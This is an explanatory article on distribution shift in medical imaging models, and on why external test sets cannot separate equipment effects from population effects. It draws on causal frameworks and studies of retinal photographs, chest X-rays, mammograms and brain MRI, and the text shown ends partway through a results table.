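# Distribution shift in medical imaging test sets: separating equipment differences from population differences

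## What can change between one set of medical images and another

Medical imaging models are programs that take an image, such as a chest X-ray or a retinal photograph, and return a diagnosis, a probability of disease or the outline of an organ or tumour. Developers train a model on images whose answers they already know, then measure its accuracy on images they kept out of training. Accuracy is often lower on images from another hospital than on images from the hospital that supplied the training data. A *distribution shift* is any difference between the data used to develop a model and the data on which people test or use it.

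Images from another hospital usually come from different machines and patients, and different people write the diagnoses. If accuracy falls, the remedy depends on which of these differences caused it. If the machines did, the hospital can adjust the images or retrain the model on images from those machines. Adjusting the images will do little if the cause is a difference in patients, and the developers then need training data from more patients similar to the hospital's.

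### From patient to image to label

Every labelled medical image depends on the patient's anatomy and any disease, the device that records part of that anatomy, and the person or laboratory test that supplies the diagnosis or outline (the *label*). *Physical imaging parameter variation drives domain shift* (Kilim, Olar and colleagues, 2022) traces distribution shift to variation in human tissue, the physical settings of the imaging and physicians' labelling. This variation breaks the usual statistical assumption that training and test images come from one distribution.

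*Causality matters in medical imaging* (Castro, Walker and Glocker, 2019) draws this chain as a causal diagram. X is the image, Y is the label the model must predict, and Z is the patient's true anatomy, which nobody observes directly. An arrow from A to B means that setting A to a different value, with all else constant, changes the probabilities of B. An arrow always runs from Z to X, because an image is an imperfect measurement of a body. D is the domain (development or test data), and an arrow from D to another variable marks a step that differs between the two.

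The place of Y depends on how the label was produced. Castro and colleagues suggest asking whether the label would have been different if somebody had edited the image beforehand. A radiologist who outlines a brain tumour on an MRI scan works from the pixels, so altering them would alter the outline. The image causes the label, and the task is *causal*. A laboratory diagnosis of melanoma from a skin biopsy would stay the same if somebody edited the photograph. The disease causes the appearance of the image, and the task is *anticausal*, since the model infers a cause from its effect. The test is harder to apply to a diagnosis taken from a radiologist's report, because the radiologist may also have had blood results.

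The diagram splits the joint probability of image, label and anatomy into separate steps:

- Causal task: P(X, Y, Z) = P(Z) · P(X ∣ Z) · P(Y ∣ X)
- Anticausal task: P(X, Y, Z) = P(Y) · P(Z ∣ Y) · P(X ∣ Z)

P(X ∣ Z) is the probability of each possible image given the anatomy. Each factor describes one real process, and any of them can change when the data come from somewhere else.

### Five kinds of shift

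A change in each factor has its own name in the scheme.

| Shift | What changes | Task | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Population | P(Z) | Causal | A model that outlines brain tumours, developed mostly on older patients, meets younger brains |
| Annotation | P(Y ∣ X) | Causal | Graders at one clinic call a borderline retinal photograph "mild", graders at another "moderate" |
| Prevalence | P(Y) | Anticausal | Half the mammograms in a research collection show cancer, against fewer than one in a hundred at screening |
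| Manifestation | P(Z ∣ Y) | Anticausal | Tumours are mostly large at one hospital and mostly small at another |
| Acquisition | P(X ∣ Z) | Either | A model developed on 3 tesla MRI scans receives 1.5 tesla scans |

Acquisition shift, the equipment difference, covers the device and also its settings, the imaging protocol and any processing of the picture. It is a change in P(X ∣ Z) because the same body would yield a different image. Population shift is a change in P(Z) because the bodies differ, while each of them would yield the same image as before. A test set contains images and labels but no direct record of Z, and the distribution of the images mixes the two factors:

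P(X) = Σ P(X ∣ Z) · P(Z), summed over all possible anatomies Z.

Retinal photographs from a new clinic might be hazier than the training images. Poor camera optics could cause this by changing P(X ∣ Z). A clinic with many older patients could also cause it by changing P(Z), because cataracts cloud the lens and scatter light. The journal version of *Causality matters in medical imaging* describes a case where both change. A research team trains a model on prostate scans taken on a 3 tesla machine from mostly younger men, and clinics then use it on 1.5 tesla scans of men with a different range of ages. The two sets of scans differ in image quality and in the size and appearance of the prostates. A model may then wrongly learn that image quality predicts the risk of cancer.

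In causal tasks with population shift alone, a predictor that is right in one population should in theory be right in another, provided P(Y ∣ X) stays the same. Castro and colleagues add two conditions: the model must be flexible enough to have captured the true relation, and the training data must cover the kinds of patient in the test set. A model trained only on adults may therefore not be right for children. In anticausal tasks, differences between patients appear as changes in P(Y) and P(Z ∣ Y) instead. The term "population shift" is also used more broadly, for both kinds of task, to mean any difference in the people imaged, such as age, sex, ancestry or other illnesses.

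Annotation shift is easy to overlook because it isn't visible in the images. Rafferty and Rajan (2025), in *Limitations of Public Chest Radiography Datasets for Artificial Intelligence*, examined four large public X-ray collections, three American and one Spanish. Software extracted most of the diagnoses from radiologists' reports, with different programs for different collections, and people checked 27% of the Spanish labels. In one Boston case, the software recorded pneumonia for a patient whose radiologist had written that nothing suggested it. A model can lose accuracy on another collection simply because the labelling software used there makes different mistakes.

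The choice of images can also produce a shift. If a researcher discards blurred scans, the result is close to an acquisition shift, even though the scanners are the same. Doctors biopsy a skin lesion only when it looks suspicious, so a collection with biopsy labels leaves out most ordinary moles.

### What a device changes in the picture

A fundus camera photographs the retina, the light-sensitive layer at the back of the eye, through the pupil. *From Retinal Pixels to Patients* (Chopra, Sparrenberg and colleagues, 2025) surveys models for diabetic retinopathy, which is diabetic damage to the retina's blood vessels. It lists sensor, optics and resolution as hardware differences between datasets, and field of view and the use of pupil-widening drops as protocol differences. The optics determine how sharp and evenly lit the picture is. A wider field of view includes lesions that a narrower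 one leaves out. The sensor and its colour processing determine how red or orange the same retina looks. Sharpening software raises contrast at edges, which makes fine vessels and small haemorrhages stand out but can also turn noise into dots.

Resolution matters because the earliest signs of diabetic retinopathy are tiny. A photograph with a 45-degree field spans roughly 13 millimetres of retina. A 60-micrometre microaneurysm (a bulge in a very small vessel) is about seven pixels wide in an image 1,500 pixels wide, and just over two in an image 500 pixels wide.

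An MRI scanner places the body in a strong magnetic field, sends in radio pulses and records the signal that hydrogen nuclei emit in response. A stronger field increases the signal relative to the noise, so a 3 tesla scanner can show finer detail than a 1.5 tesla one. It also changes the contrast between tissues, because it alters how quickly their nuclei return to equilibrium after a pulse. The sequence, meaning the timing of pulses and readings, determines what looks bright. For example, fluid is dark in a T1-weighted image and bright in a T2-weighted one. Brightness in ordinary MRI has no fixed physical unit, so the same tissue can get different numbers on two scanners even when their sequences have the same name.

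Pathology images are made in two stages. A laboratory first cuts tissue into thin slices and dyes them, most often with haematoxylin, which colours cell nuclei blue-purple, and eosin, which colours their surroundings pink. Dye strength, staining time and slice thickness affect the colours. A slide scanner then photographs the glass slide through a microscope lens, and its lamp, lens, sensor and colour correction also affect the colours.

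Processing done long after an X-ray is taken can leave traces in the image. Rafferty and Rajan note that the public X-ray collections had their resolution reduced and contrast adjusted in very different ways before release, and that most such collections don't document these steps. They trained a classifier to identify which collection an X-ray came from, and it was almost always right. This result doesn't show whether the classifier relied on traces of the machines and processing or on features of the patients.

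### Measures of accuracy

An *internal test set* comes from the same source as the training images but contains none of them, while an *external test set* comes from a source that supplied no training images. *A practical guide to the implementation of AI in orthopaedic research* explains that an internal set shares its hospital, period and patients' ethnic make-up with the training set, so testing on it cannot show how a model performs when those change.

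Most diagnostic models return a score, and a threshold turns the score into a yes or a no. *Sensitivity* is the share of diseased patients the model flags, and *specificity* is the share of healthy patients it does not flag. The *AUC* (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) does not depend on a threshold. It is the probability that the model scores a random diseased case above a random healthy one, and random guessing gives 0.5. *Calibration* is the agreement between predicted and actual risk. If a well-calibrated model gives a group of patients a 20% probability of disease, about 20 in 100 of them have it. The *Dice score* measures how closely the region a model outlines matches a reference region. It is twice the area of overlap divided by the sum of the two areas, and it runs from 0 for no overlap to 1 for identical outlines.

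The same shift can change some of these measures and leave others unchanged. Suppose a new scanner raises every patient's score by the same amount. The ranking of patients does not change, so the AUC stays the same. The old threshold now flags more people, both diseased and healthy, so sensitivity rises and specificity falls. A study that reports only the AUC would miss this. Rafferty and Rajan set thresholds on each training collection, applied them to the other three and found pronounced drops in the F1 score, which combines sensitivity with the share of flagged patients who have the disease. But F1 also falls when the disease is rarer, so a lower F1 does not necessarily mean the model has become worse at telling sick patients from healthy ones.

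If only the prevalence changes, sensitivity, specificity and AUC stay the same, apart from chance variation, because none of them depends on the ratio of diseased to healthy patients. The share of positive results that are correct does change. Among 1,000 patients of whom 20% have the disease, a model with 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity flags 180 correctly and 80 wrongly, so 69% of its flags are correct. At a prevalence of 5%, it flags 45 correctly and 95 wrongly, so only 32% are correct. *Why do probabilistic clinical models fail to transport between sites* states that calibration is especially vulnerable, but that differences in prevalence are easy to accommodate, at least in simple linear models.

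### Same device, different severity

A test's sensitivity depends on how ill the patients are, although textbooks often treat it as fixed. For example, a model for diabetic retinopathy might detect 60% of mild cases and 95% of severe ones. An eye hospital and a screening programme could each test it on 100 people with the disease, using the same camera and settings, and still measure different sensitivities if one group had more severe cases.

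| | Mild cases detected | Severe cases detected | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eye hospital | 12 of 20 | 76 of 80 | 88% |
| Screening programme | 48 of 80 | 19 of 20 | 67% |

Sensitivity is 21 percentage points lower in the screening programme, although the camera and the model's performance on each grade of disease are unchanged. In the notation of Castro and colleagues, P(Z ∣ Y) has changed. The AUC would normally fall too, because mild cases have scores closer to those of healthy people. Reporting results separately for each grade would show that the drop comes from a different mix of grades.

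Clinical researchers use the term *spectrum bias* for the distortion caused by an unrepresentative mix of cases. *Deep learning models for pancreatic cancer detection on CT*, a meta-analysis of 15 studies, identifies a risk of this bias in every study because all were retrospective, and retrospective collections may contain too many advanced tumours.

### How often accuracy falls on external data

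*External Validation of Deep Learning Algorithms for Radiologic Diagnosis* (Yu, Mohajer and Eng, 2022) is the best-known count of how often deep-learning models (neural networks with many layers) perform worse on external data. It covers 83 studies, published from January 2015 to April 2021, that tested 86 algorithms on external data. Performance was lower on the external data for 70 of the 86. The drop was at least 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1 for 42 algorithms, and at least 0.10 for 21. Such tests were rare at the time. *Exploring Model Generalizability*, Gao's summary for the journal that published the review, puts them at 83 of 6,018 papers.

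No study characteristic was associated with the size of the loss, not even the number of images or institutions used to develop the model. The studies covered different body parts and diseases and used different performance measures, so Yu and colleagues could not pool them into one estimate. Publication bias is also possible. If developers tend not to publish poor external results, typical losses are larger than the published ones.

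Some algorithms did better on external data, and the reviewers distrust this too. Radiology Business' *Most imaging AI algorithms perform unimpressively in external validation exercises* reprints their comments on the algorithm that improved most, whose external test set was a public collection of breast ultrasound images with very straightforward examples. The difficulty of the cases in a test set can raise or lower an algorithm's score.

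Newer reviews are narrower in scope. Suleman, Mursaleen and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing the generalizability of artificial intelligence in radiology*, searched for CT and MRI studies from January 2022 to June 2025 and kept six. The median loss of AUC was about 0.03, but six studies are too few to establish a general rate. One model for neck fractures kept its sensitivity (85% internally, 86% externally) while its specificity fell from 94% to 70% on older trauma patients. Suleman and colleagues suggest that either the anatomy of older people or differences in scan quality caused the drop. In fetal ultrasound, *Uncertainty-Calibrated Explainable Artificial Intelligence for Fetal Ultrasound Plane Classification* (2026) includes 27 studies with external data, 35% of those it covers. Their median loss of accuracy was 0.064, and the middle half of the losses ran from 0.031 to 0.118.

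External testing remains uncommon in some fields, and an "external" test set may be closely related to the training data. Of 213 studies in *A systematic review of machine learning approaches for MRI-based brain tumor analysis*, 40 included an external test. Most of those used another public benchmark, sometimes a different edition of the one used for training.

### A mammography test with all five shifts

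*Multi-site validation of an interpretable model to analyze breast masses* (Moffett, Barnett and colleagues, 2025) goes through the five shifts one by one for a single model, which was trained on images from Duke University. The model classifies the edge of a breast mass and uses that classification to estimate whether the mass is malignant. The external images came from Emory University and from iCAD, a company that sells software for reading mammograms.

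| | Duke (internal) | Emory | iCAD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machines | 63 GE, 15 Hologic | 103 Hologic | 234 GE, 124 Hologic, 91 Siemens |
| Aged 50 or under | 17% | 30% | 10% |
| Malignant | 36 of 78 | 27 of 103 | 447 of 449 |
| Edge labels | One specialist | Several radiologists, during routine care | Several radiologists, two categories only |

The AUC for classifying edges fell from 0.95 at Duke to 0.63 at Emory. Two other models trained on the same data lost nearly as much, which suggests that the cause is the data rather than one model's design. The AUC for malignancy fell less, by an average of 0.12 across the three models, and the confidence intervals for the two sites overlapped. Moffett and colleagues trust the malignancy results more because biopsy determined malignancy at every site, whereas classifying edges requires judgement. Disagreement between labellers probably explains part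 of the larger fall for edges. The evidence for manifestation shift is the weakest of the five, because Moffett and colleagues inferred it from the fall in performance rather than measuring it.

The Emory results also cannot show how much of the 0.12 came from differences in equipment and how much from differences in patients. Separating the two would require results for each combination of old and new equipment with old and new patients, and Duke's test set had only 15 Hologic images for such a comparison.

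## Test sets in which the equipment and the patients change together

Two devices and two groups of patients make four combinations, and an ordinary external test covers only two of them. Suppose a developer trains a model at one hospital and measures an accuracy of 0.92 there. At another hospital, with a different make of scanner and different patients, the accuracy is 0.80. In the table, "old" means the hospital that supplied the training images and "new" means the other one.

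| | Old population | New population |
|---|---|---|
| Old device | 0.92 | Not measured |
| New device | Not measured | 0.80 |

The drop is 12 percentage points. Its cause depends on the two missing numbers, and very different pairs of numbers fit the same result.

| Main cause of the drop | New device, old population | Old device, new population |
|---|---|---|
| Device | 0.81 | 0.91 |
| Population | 0.91 | 0.81 |
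| Interaction | 0.91 | 0.91 |

If the device is the main cause, the new scanner lowers performance by 11 points with either population, and the new patients lower it by 1. If the population is the main cause, these figures swap. An *interaction* means that the effect of the device depends on who the patients are. In the last row, either change alone lowers performance by 1 point, but both together lower it by 12. This could happen if the new scanner blurred small tumours and only the new population had many of them. The old scanner would show the small tumours clearly, and the old population's large tumours would be visible on both machines.

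Write A(d, p) for the accuracy on device d with population p. The total change is the sum of three parts:

- Device effect: A(new, old) − A(old, old)
- Population effect: A(old, new) − A(old, old)
- Interaction: A(new, new) − A(new, old) − A(old, new) + A(old, old)

The interaction is −0.10 in the last row of the table and zero in the other two rows. An external test measures only the sum, −0.12, so there is one equation with three unknowns.

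When the effects of device and population interact, the device's share of the drop in accuracy depends on which change is counted first, even if accuracy is known for all four combinations of device and population. If the device changes first, accuracy falls from 0.92 to 0.91, then to 0.80 when the population changes, so the device seems to account for 1 point of the drop. If the population changes first, the device seems to account for 11 points. Shapley shares, a method from game theory, average over the two orders, but calculating them also requires all four accuracies.

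### Why more images do not help

A larger test set makes the 12-point drop more certain but doesn't fill either empty cell. Adding a third hospital with its own scanner and patients makes the table three by three, with only three of the nine cells measured.

Statistical adjustment fails for the same reason. An analyst might fit a regression that predicts whether the model is right from one variable for the device and another for the population. In this data the two variables are identical, because all the patients from the new population, and no others, were scanned on the new device. The regression therefore can't separate the effect of the device from the effect of the population. This problem, in which two possible causes vary together, is called *confounding*.

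These test sets lack *overlap*, which requires images of comparable patients from each device. In symbols, P(device = d ∣ patient type) must be above zero for every device d and every type of patient in the comparison. Overlap can also be partial. If one hospital scans people aged 50 to 90 and the other scans people aged 40 to 80, an analyst can compare the devices on patients aged 50 to 80. The two groups may still differ in unrecorded ways, such as how long they had symptoms before the scan.

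### Effects that cancel

A test set can also hide a serious problem when the two effects have opposite signs. Suppose accuracy is 0.85 at both hospitals:

| | Old population | New population |
|---|---|---|
| Old device | 0.85 | 0.93 |
| New device | 0.77 | 0.85 |

The new scanner lowers the model's accuracy by 8 points, but disease is easier to see in the new population, which raises accuracy by 8 points. The external test measures only the combined effect. Accuracy is 0.85 on both the original and external test sets, so the model appears to work well with the new scanner. If the original hospital then bought that scanner, the model's accuracy there would fall to 0.77.

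### American and Indian retinal photographs

Band, Rudner and colleagues (2022), in *Benchmarking Bayesian Deep Learning on Diabetic Retinopathy Detection Tasks*, deliberately built a test in which both the equipment and the patients change. This test is the Country Shift task of their RETINA Benchmark, which is unrelated to another retinal dataset with the same name. They wanted to know whether a model's estimates of its own uncertainty stay useful on unfamiliar data, so they didn't need to separate the two causes.

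The training images were 35,126 retinal photographs from EyePACS, an American collection. The internal test set had 42,670 more from the same source, and the external test set had 2,929 from APTOS, an Indian collection with different patients and cameras. The Indian images are noisier and have distinct visual artefacts. Experts graded every photograph from 0 (no diabetic retinopathy) to 4 (the most advanced form). The models had to decide whether the grade was 2 or higher, the level at which guidelines call for referral to an eye specialist.

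Band and colleagues compared twelve versions of one standard neural network. The simplest was an ordinary deterministic network, which always gives the same output for the same image, and the others estimated uncertainty by methods such as averaging several networks. All twelve had a higher AUC but lower accuracy on the Indian images than on the American ones. For the deterministic network, AUC rose from 0.874 to 0.922 while accuracy fell from 88.6% to 86.2%. Accuracy, unlike AUC, depends on the threshold and the prevalence. On the American test set, for example, always answering "no" would give an accuracy of 81%.

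The benchmark then simulates a clinic in which a model passes difficult cases to a human expert. The model is most uncertain when it gives a 50% probability of disease, and confident when it gives 1% or 99%. Band and colleagues removed the images with the most uncertain predictions and measured performance on the rest. If the uncertainty estimates are good, the remaining images are the easier ones and performance improves. The deterministic network's performance improved only on the American images.

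| Share of images sent to an expert | American AUC | American accuracy | Indian AUC | Indian accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.874 | 88.6% | 0.922 | 86.2% |
| 50% | 0.911 | 95.9% | 0.801 | 87.6% |
| 70% | 0.949 | 96.5% | 0.554 | 85.4% |

When 70% of the Indian images were removed, the AUC on the rest was close to chance. The network was wrong on 14.6% of the Indian images about which it was most confident, compared with 3.5% of the equivalent American images. Nine of the twelve versions had a lower AUC on the Indian images when half of those images were referred to experts.

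Britain's National Health Service recommends at least 85% sensitivity and 80% specificity for automated diagnosis of diabetic retinopathy. Nearly all versions met that standard on the Indian photographs, but most failed it on the American ones, a difference that a developer who looked only at the AUC would have missed.

The two collections also have different proportions of each grade, which alone could have explained the results. To check, Band and colleagues drew 10,000 images at random, with replacement, from the Indian test set so that the grades had the American proportions. The AUC advantage grew. Referral improved slightly but still worked much worse than on the American images. They concluded that other factors affected the results, and named demographics and camera type as candidates.

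The rebalancing rules out differences in grade proportions as an explanation, but little else. Two photographs with the same grade can show different lesions. The graders may also have differed, and Band and colleagues note that some labels in these collections are wrong. If the American labels contain more errors, the measured AUC would be lower on the American data even if the model performed equally well on both collections.

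The rise of 0.048 in AUC therefore has many possible explanations. Easier cases among the Indian patients might have raised it by 0.08 while the noisier images lowered it by 0.03. Or the cameras might have had no effect on the AUC but caused all of the referral problems.

Another experiment in the same work shows that image processing alone can change the result substantially. Before analysis, a program subtracts the local average colour from each photograph, with one setting controlling the size of the area averaged. For an average of three networks, changing that setting from 30 to 20 raised the AUC on the Indian images from 0.674 to 0.822 when 70% went to experts. On the American images, the AUC fell slightly, from 0.950 to 0.938. The patients were the same in both runs, so image appearance plausibly affects the result. But the experiment doesn't measure the effect of the cameras, because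 the setting changed the images from both countries and changing a colour filter isn't equivalent to changing the camera.

These networks date from 2022, and current models would score differently. The missing cells would be missing for any model.

### When the hospital predicts the disease

A test set that combines several hospitals covers several devices and populations, but it can create a new problem if the disease is much more common at one hospital than at another. The classic demonstration is *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (Zech, Badgeley and colleagues, 2018), published when almost nobody had tested X-ray models at outside hospitals. Its scores are out of date, but the mistake it describes is still easy to make.

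The study used 158,323 chest X-rays from three American sources:

| | Mount Sinai Hospital | National Institutes of Health (NIH) | Indiana University network |
|---|---|---|---|
| X-rays | 42,396 | 112,120 | 3,807 |
| Mean age | 63 | 47 | 50 |
| Labelled as pneumonia | 34.2% | 1.2% | 1.0% |

Zech and colleagues trained a model on X-rays from Mount Sinai and the NIH together. On new X-rays, its AUC was 0.805 at Mount Sinai, 0.733 at the NIH and 0.815 in Indiana, so it did about as well in Indiana as at the two hospitals it was trained on. But its AUC was 0.931 when the X-rays from those two hospitals were pooled, and comparing only that figure with Indiana's makes the model seem to have lost much of its skill at an unfamiliar hospital.

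The pooled score was high because the hospital alone was enough to make a good guess about pneumonia. About 91% of the pneumonia cases came from Mount Sinai, and about 80% of the other X-rays came from the NIH. The AUC is calculated from pairs of one patient with pneumonia and one without, and in about 73% of these pairs the patient with pneumonia was at Mount Sinai and the other was at the NIH. A rule that ranks every Mount Sinai patient above every NIH patient gets all of those pairs right. It also gets half credit for the 25% of pairs in which both patients come from the same hospital, so its AUC is about 0.86. Zech and colleagues measured 0.861.

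A model can only use this shortcut if it can recognise the hospital from the image. A separate network did so for more than 99.9% of the X-rays from Mount Sinai and the NIH. One clue was the metal markers that technicians place beside the patient to show left and right, but they were not necessary. Zech and colleagues divided NIH images into 49 regions and found that an average of 36 were each enough to identify the hospital with at least 95% certainty.

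They then tested the shortcut directly. They drew five samples of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital, and kept the overall rate of pneumonia at 5% while changing how the cases were divided between the hospitals. Each sample supplied both training and test images.

| Pneumonia at Mount Sinai | Pneumonia at the NIH | AUC at the two hospitals together | AUC in Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |
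| 9% | 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 5% | 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% | 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |

The gap between internal and external performance almost vanished when the hospitals had equal pneumonia rates and reached 0.26 when the rates were most unequal. The hospitals were the same in all five samples, so a large gap can come from the link between hospital and disease. The Indiana figures are imprecise because only 39 of its X-rays showed pneumonia, but the pooled scores alone show how much the shortcut raised performance.

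As with Rafferty and Rajan's classifier, the clues that identified the hospital could have come from the equipment or the patients. Most of the Mount Sinai X-rays came from portable machines, which staff use for inpatients too unstable to travel to the radiology department. All the Indiana patients were outpatients. The labels differed as well, because the software at Mount Sinai counted pneumonia as present whenever the radiologist mentioned it as a possibility. Zech and colleagues say the main limitation of their study is that they could not separate these factors.

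Equipment and patients can also change together inside one hospital. At Mount Sinai, the inpatient wards used portable machines from Konica Minolta and the emergency department used machines from Fujifilm. Pneumonia was present in 41.1% of the portable X-rays from the wards and 32.8% of those from the emergency department. A network identified the department correctly for all 6,254 test images. The hospital's archive stored the Fujifilm images with black and white reversed, which the researchers noticed only when they looked at the images afterwards. An internal test set from such a hospital has the same confounding as an external one.

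Models trained at a single hospital avoid the problem with pooling. The model trained at Mount Sinai had an AUC of 0.802 there and 0.717 at the NIH, a loss of 0.085. But a model trained on the NIH's own X-rays reached only 0.750 on the same test set. This suggests that more than half of the loss arose because the NIH test set was harder for both models, and that the rest, about 0.03, arose because the Mount Sinai model wasn't trained on NIH data. The split is rough, since the training sets differed in size and the confidence intervals overlap. It also doesn't separate the effects of equipment from those of patients, because milder disease, poorer images or worse labels could each make a test set harder.

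### Benchmarks that list the differences side by side

Later benchmarks cover many more diseases and devices, and some carefully document the differences between their datasets. *BenchMD* (Wantlin, Wu and colleagues, 2023) combines 19 public datasets covering seven kinds of medical data, five of them images. For each kind, a model is trained on one dataset and tested on one or more others from different hospitals. The dataset descriptions group the differences into demographics, collection technology and annotation.

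In the mammography data, the equipment, the patients and the proportion of images with lesions all differ between training and test. The training images are digital mammograms taken in Vietnam between 2018 and 2020, and some contain no lesions. The test images are scans of film mammograms taken in the United States between 1988 and 1999, and every one contains a lesion. If a model does badly on this test, the cause could be the film, the different patients or the absence of normal cases.

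The retinal datasets have the same problem. The training photographs come from France and were taken with one model of Topcon camera. One test set comes from Japan and was taken with a different camera, and its graders merged two of the five grades into one. The other test set is the Indian APTOS collection, whose full range of cameras is unknown. Tabulating its photographs by device and population would require knowing which camera took each one.

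The headings are less separate than they look. Under demographics, Wantlin and colleagues mostly list countries, hospitals and dates, which are weak evidence of patients' ages or illnesses. For retinal images, they also list differences in picture quality under demographics, although a camera could cause those. They do not mention equipment when describing the chest X-ray datasets. For their main results, they average the external AUC over all the test datasets for each kind of data. This is reasonable for comparing training methods, which was their purpose, but it hides even the differences between one external dataset and another.

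Azizi, Culp and colleagues (2022), in *Robust and Efficient Medical Imaging with Self-Supervision*, ran a similar comparison on six tasks. Their method, REMEDIS, pretrains a network on ordinary photographs and then on unlabelled medical images before training it on diagnoses. They attribute the shifts between their datasets to "data acquisition devices or clinical demographics" and do not try to separate the two effects. The table gives REMEDIS's scores, which are AUCs except in the skin task, where the score is the share of cases in which the correct diagnosis was among the model's top three.

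| Task | Training source | External source | Internal | External | External, after retraining there |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skin conditions | US remote consultations | Skin cancer clinics in Australia and New Zealand | 0.926 | 0.763 | 0.864 |
| Diabetic swelling of the retina | Thailand | Australia | 0.902 | 0.731 | 0.816 |
| Chest X-ray findings | Stanford | NIH | 0.833 | 0.798 | 0.835 |
| Cancer in lymph nodes | Breast cancer | Colorectal cancer | 0.954 | 0.876 | 0.958 |
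| Survival with colorectal cancer | Graz, 1984–2007 | Graz, 2008–2013 | 0.748 | 0.712 | 0.798 |
| Breast cancer | UK | US | 0.870 | 0.725 | 0.750 |

In some of these tests, more changes than the equipment and the patients. In the skin task, a panel of dermatologists diagnosed the training images, while the diagnoses for the external images came from biopsies. In the lymph node task, the type of cancer also changes. The survival task uses data from the same institution, which should make the populations more alike, but treatment and slide preparation may both have changed over the years.

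Retraining on American mammograms recovered only 0.025 of the 0.145 that the breast cancer model had lost (last column). Unfamiliarity with the new data was therefore probably a small part of the problem, and the American test set was probably harder for other reasons, although a smaller training set may also have limited the retrained model's performance. In the lymph node task, retraining recovered the entire loss. But retraining exposes the model to new machines and new patients at the same time, so the amount recovered doesn't separate their effects.

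### Seventeen brain MRI datasets

Foundation models are pretrained on large image collections, and other researchers reuse their features for many tasks. Their developers often pool public datasets, so differences between datasets matter for training as well as testing. *Dataset-Specific Encoding of Image Content Underlies Cross-Dataset Failure in Brain MRI* (Luu and Tuchinov, October 2026) is one of the most detailed attempts to explain why such features fail on new datasets. The study uses 4,167 scans from 17 public datasets. Most of these datasets cover a single disease and age range, and Luu and Tuchinov state that dataset identity is confounded with both.

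They compared eight ways of turning a scan into a list of numbers, or *features*. Four were brain-specific or general medical foundation models, and four were simpler baselines, including an untrained network. A simple classifier then used the features to predict which of four types of MRI sequence produced the scan. They chose this task because they knew the sequence of every scan, whereas the datasets have few diagnoses in common.

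When the classifier was trained and tested on scans from the same dataset, its average accuracy was between 0.84 and 0.97, depending on the features. When it was trained on 16 datasets and tested on the remaining one, accuracy was between 0.44 and 0.72, where guessing would give 0.25. Luu and Tuchinov tested three explanations for the drop. These are easiest to picture if each scan is a point in a space with one dimension per feature.

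The models' features predict the source dataset with an accuracy of 0.84 to 0.95 across 17 datasets. Revealing the source does not by itself prevent transfer, since the model whose features predicted it best, 3DINO, was also the best at recognising sequences in new datasets.

Each dataset's points occupy a different region. If all the points in a dataset had shifted together by the same amount, subtracting the dataset's average would realign them with the other datasets. Subtracting the average made no significant difference to sequence recognition.

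**The differences between sequences vary in direction across datasets.** In each dataset, one can draw an arrow from the centre of all the scans to the average scan of one sequence. A classifier trained on some datasets works on another only if the arrows point in roughly the same direction. Accuracy was higher on datasets whose arrows agreed more closely with those of the training datasets (rank correlation 0.60, where 1 means identical order).

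The results were partly different for a classifier that predicted the patient's sex. Its accuracy on new datasets was between 0.51 and 0.69, where guessing gives 0.50. With the simplest features, a set of image statistics, subtracting each dataset's average raised accuracy from 0.51 to 0.61, so part of the failure with those features came from shifts of whole datasets.

These tests describe the form of the failure but cannot show whether equipment or population caused it, because either could produce any of the three patterns. A whole dataset could move because its scanner makes every image brighter or because its patients are older and have smaller brains. The arrow for a T2-weighted scan could turn because of different pulse timings or because of tumours, which look different from healthy tissue on T2. If each of the 17 datasets had its own equipment and its own population, there would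 be 289 possible combinations of equipment and population, and the study would cover 17 of them. The analysis used scanner identity for only one dataset.

Luu and Tuchinov also tried to remove the differences between datasets without knowing their cause, using four standard methods for removing information about the source dataset from the features. None of the 32 combinations of method and features significantly improved the recognition of sequences in new datasets, and most made it worse. One method, LEACE, almost erased the source from the neural networks' features, but it also lowered accuracy on the training datasets by 0.14 to 0.24. Removing the same number of random directions lowered accuracy by at most 0.05. The information about the source therefore partly overlapped with the information about the scan's content. They note that correction has worked in other research where the same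 people were scanned on more than one machine, but these public datasets do not include such scans.

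## Comparing devices within one patient population

A hospital network that owns two kinds of scanner can test a model on a new device without changing the population. Researchers train the model on images from device A, then test it on two sets of images from the same network, one from each device. The second set fills the missing cell for a new device and the old population, one of the two missing cells. No patient has to be scanned twice, and the network's existing archive is often enough because most image files record which machine produced them.

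The difference between the two scores equals the effect of the device only if patients go to each device for reasons unrelated to how hard they are to diagnose. Let C(d) be 1 if the model would diagnose a patient correctly from an image taken on device d, and 0 otherwise. Every patient has a C(A) and a C(B), but we can observe only one of them for a patient scanned once. The comparison is fair if the patients who went to A and those who went to B have the same average C(A) and the same average C(B).

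Sending each patient to whichever room is free comes close to assigning devices at random. In many hospitals, though, the choice of device is related to the type of patient. The sickest inpatients may get portable X-rays, as at Mount Sinai, and larger patients may need an MRI scanner with a wider opening. A specialist clinic may own the newest camera and also see the most difficult cases. When a hospital replaces a scanner, images from the old and new devices come from different periods, and referral habits may have changed in between.

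### Two retinal cameras in São Paulo

*From Canon to Nikon* (Tang, 2026) applied this design to BRSET, a public collection of Brazilian retinal photographs. The collection has 16,266 photographs of 8,524 patients from three outpatient eye centres in São Paulo, 10,592 taken with a Canon CR-2 and 5,674 with a Nikon NF5050 (Nakayama, Restrepo and colleagues, *BRSET*, 2024). Staff widened the patients' pupils with drops before taking the pictures, and one retina specialist labelled every image. The country, the use of drops and the labeller are therefore the same for both cameras.

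Tang used RETFound-Green, a foundation model pretrained on 75,000 retinal photographs, without changing it. For each of 12 tasks, Tang trained five standard classifiers on the model's features at four image resolutions, giving 20 combinations of classifier and resolution. All the training images came from the Canon. Tang selected one combination per task using Canon validation images, then tested it on 2,191 other Canon images and 5,639 Nikon images. The table gives the results for the 11 yes-or-no tasks, with the number of images in the whole collection that show each finding.

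| Finding | Images with it | Canon AUC | Nikon AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetic retinopathy | 1,046 | 0.940 | 0.946 |
| Macular oedema (swelling of the central retina) | 402 | 0.952 | 0.952 |
| Scar | 290 | 0.964 | 0.955 |
| Signs of severe short sight | 268 | 0.991 | 0.975 |
| Enlarged cup of the optic nerve | 3,202 | 0.871 | 0.850 |
| Naevus (a mole in the eye) | 134 | 0.840 | 0.795 |
| Blocked vessel | 103 | 0.954 | 0.906 |
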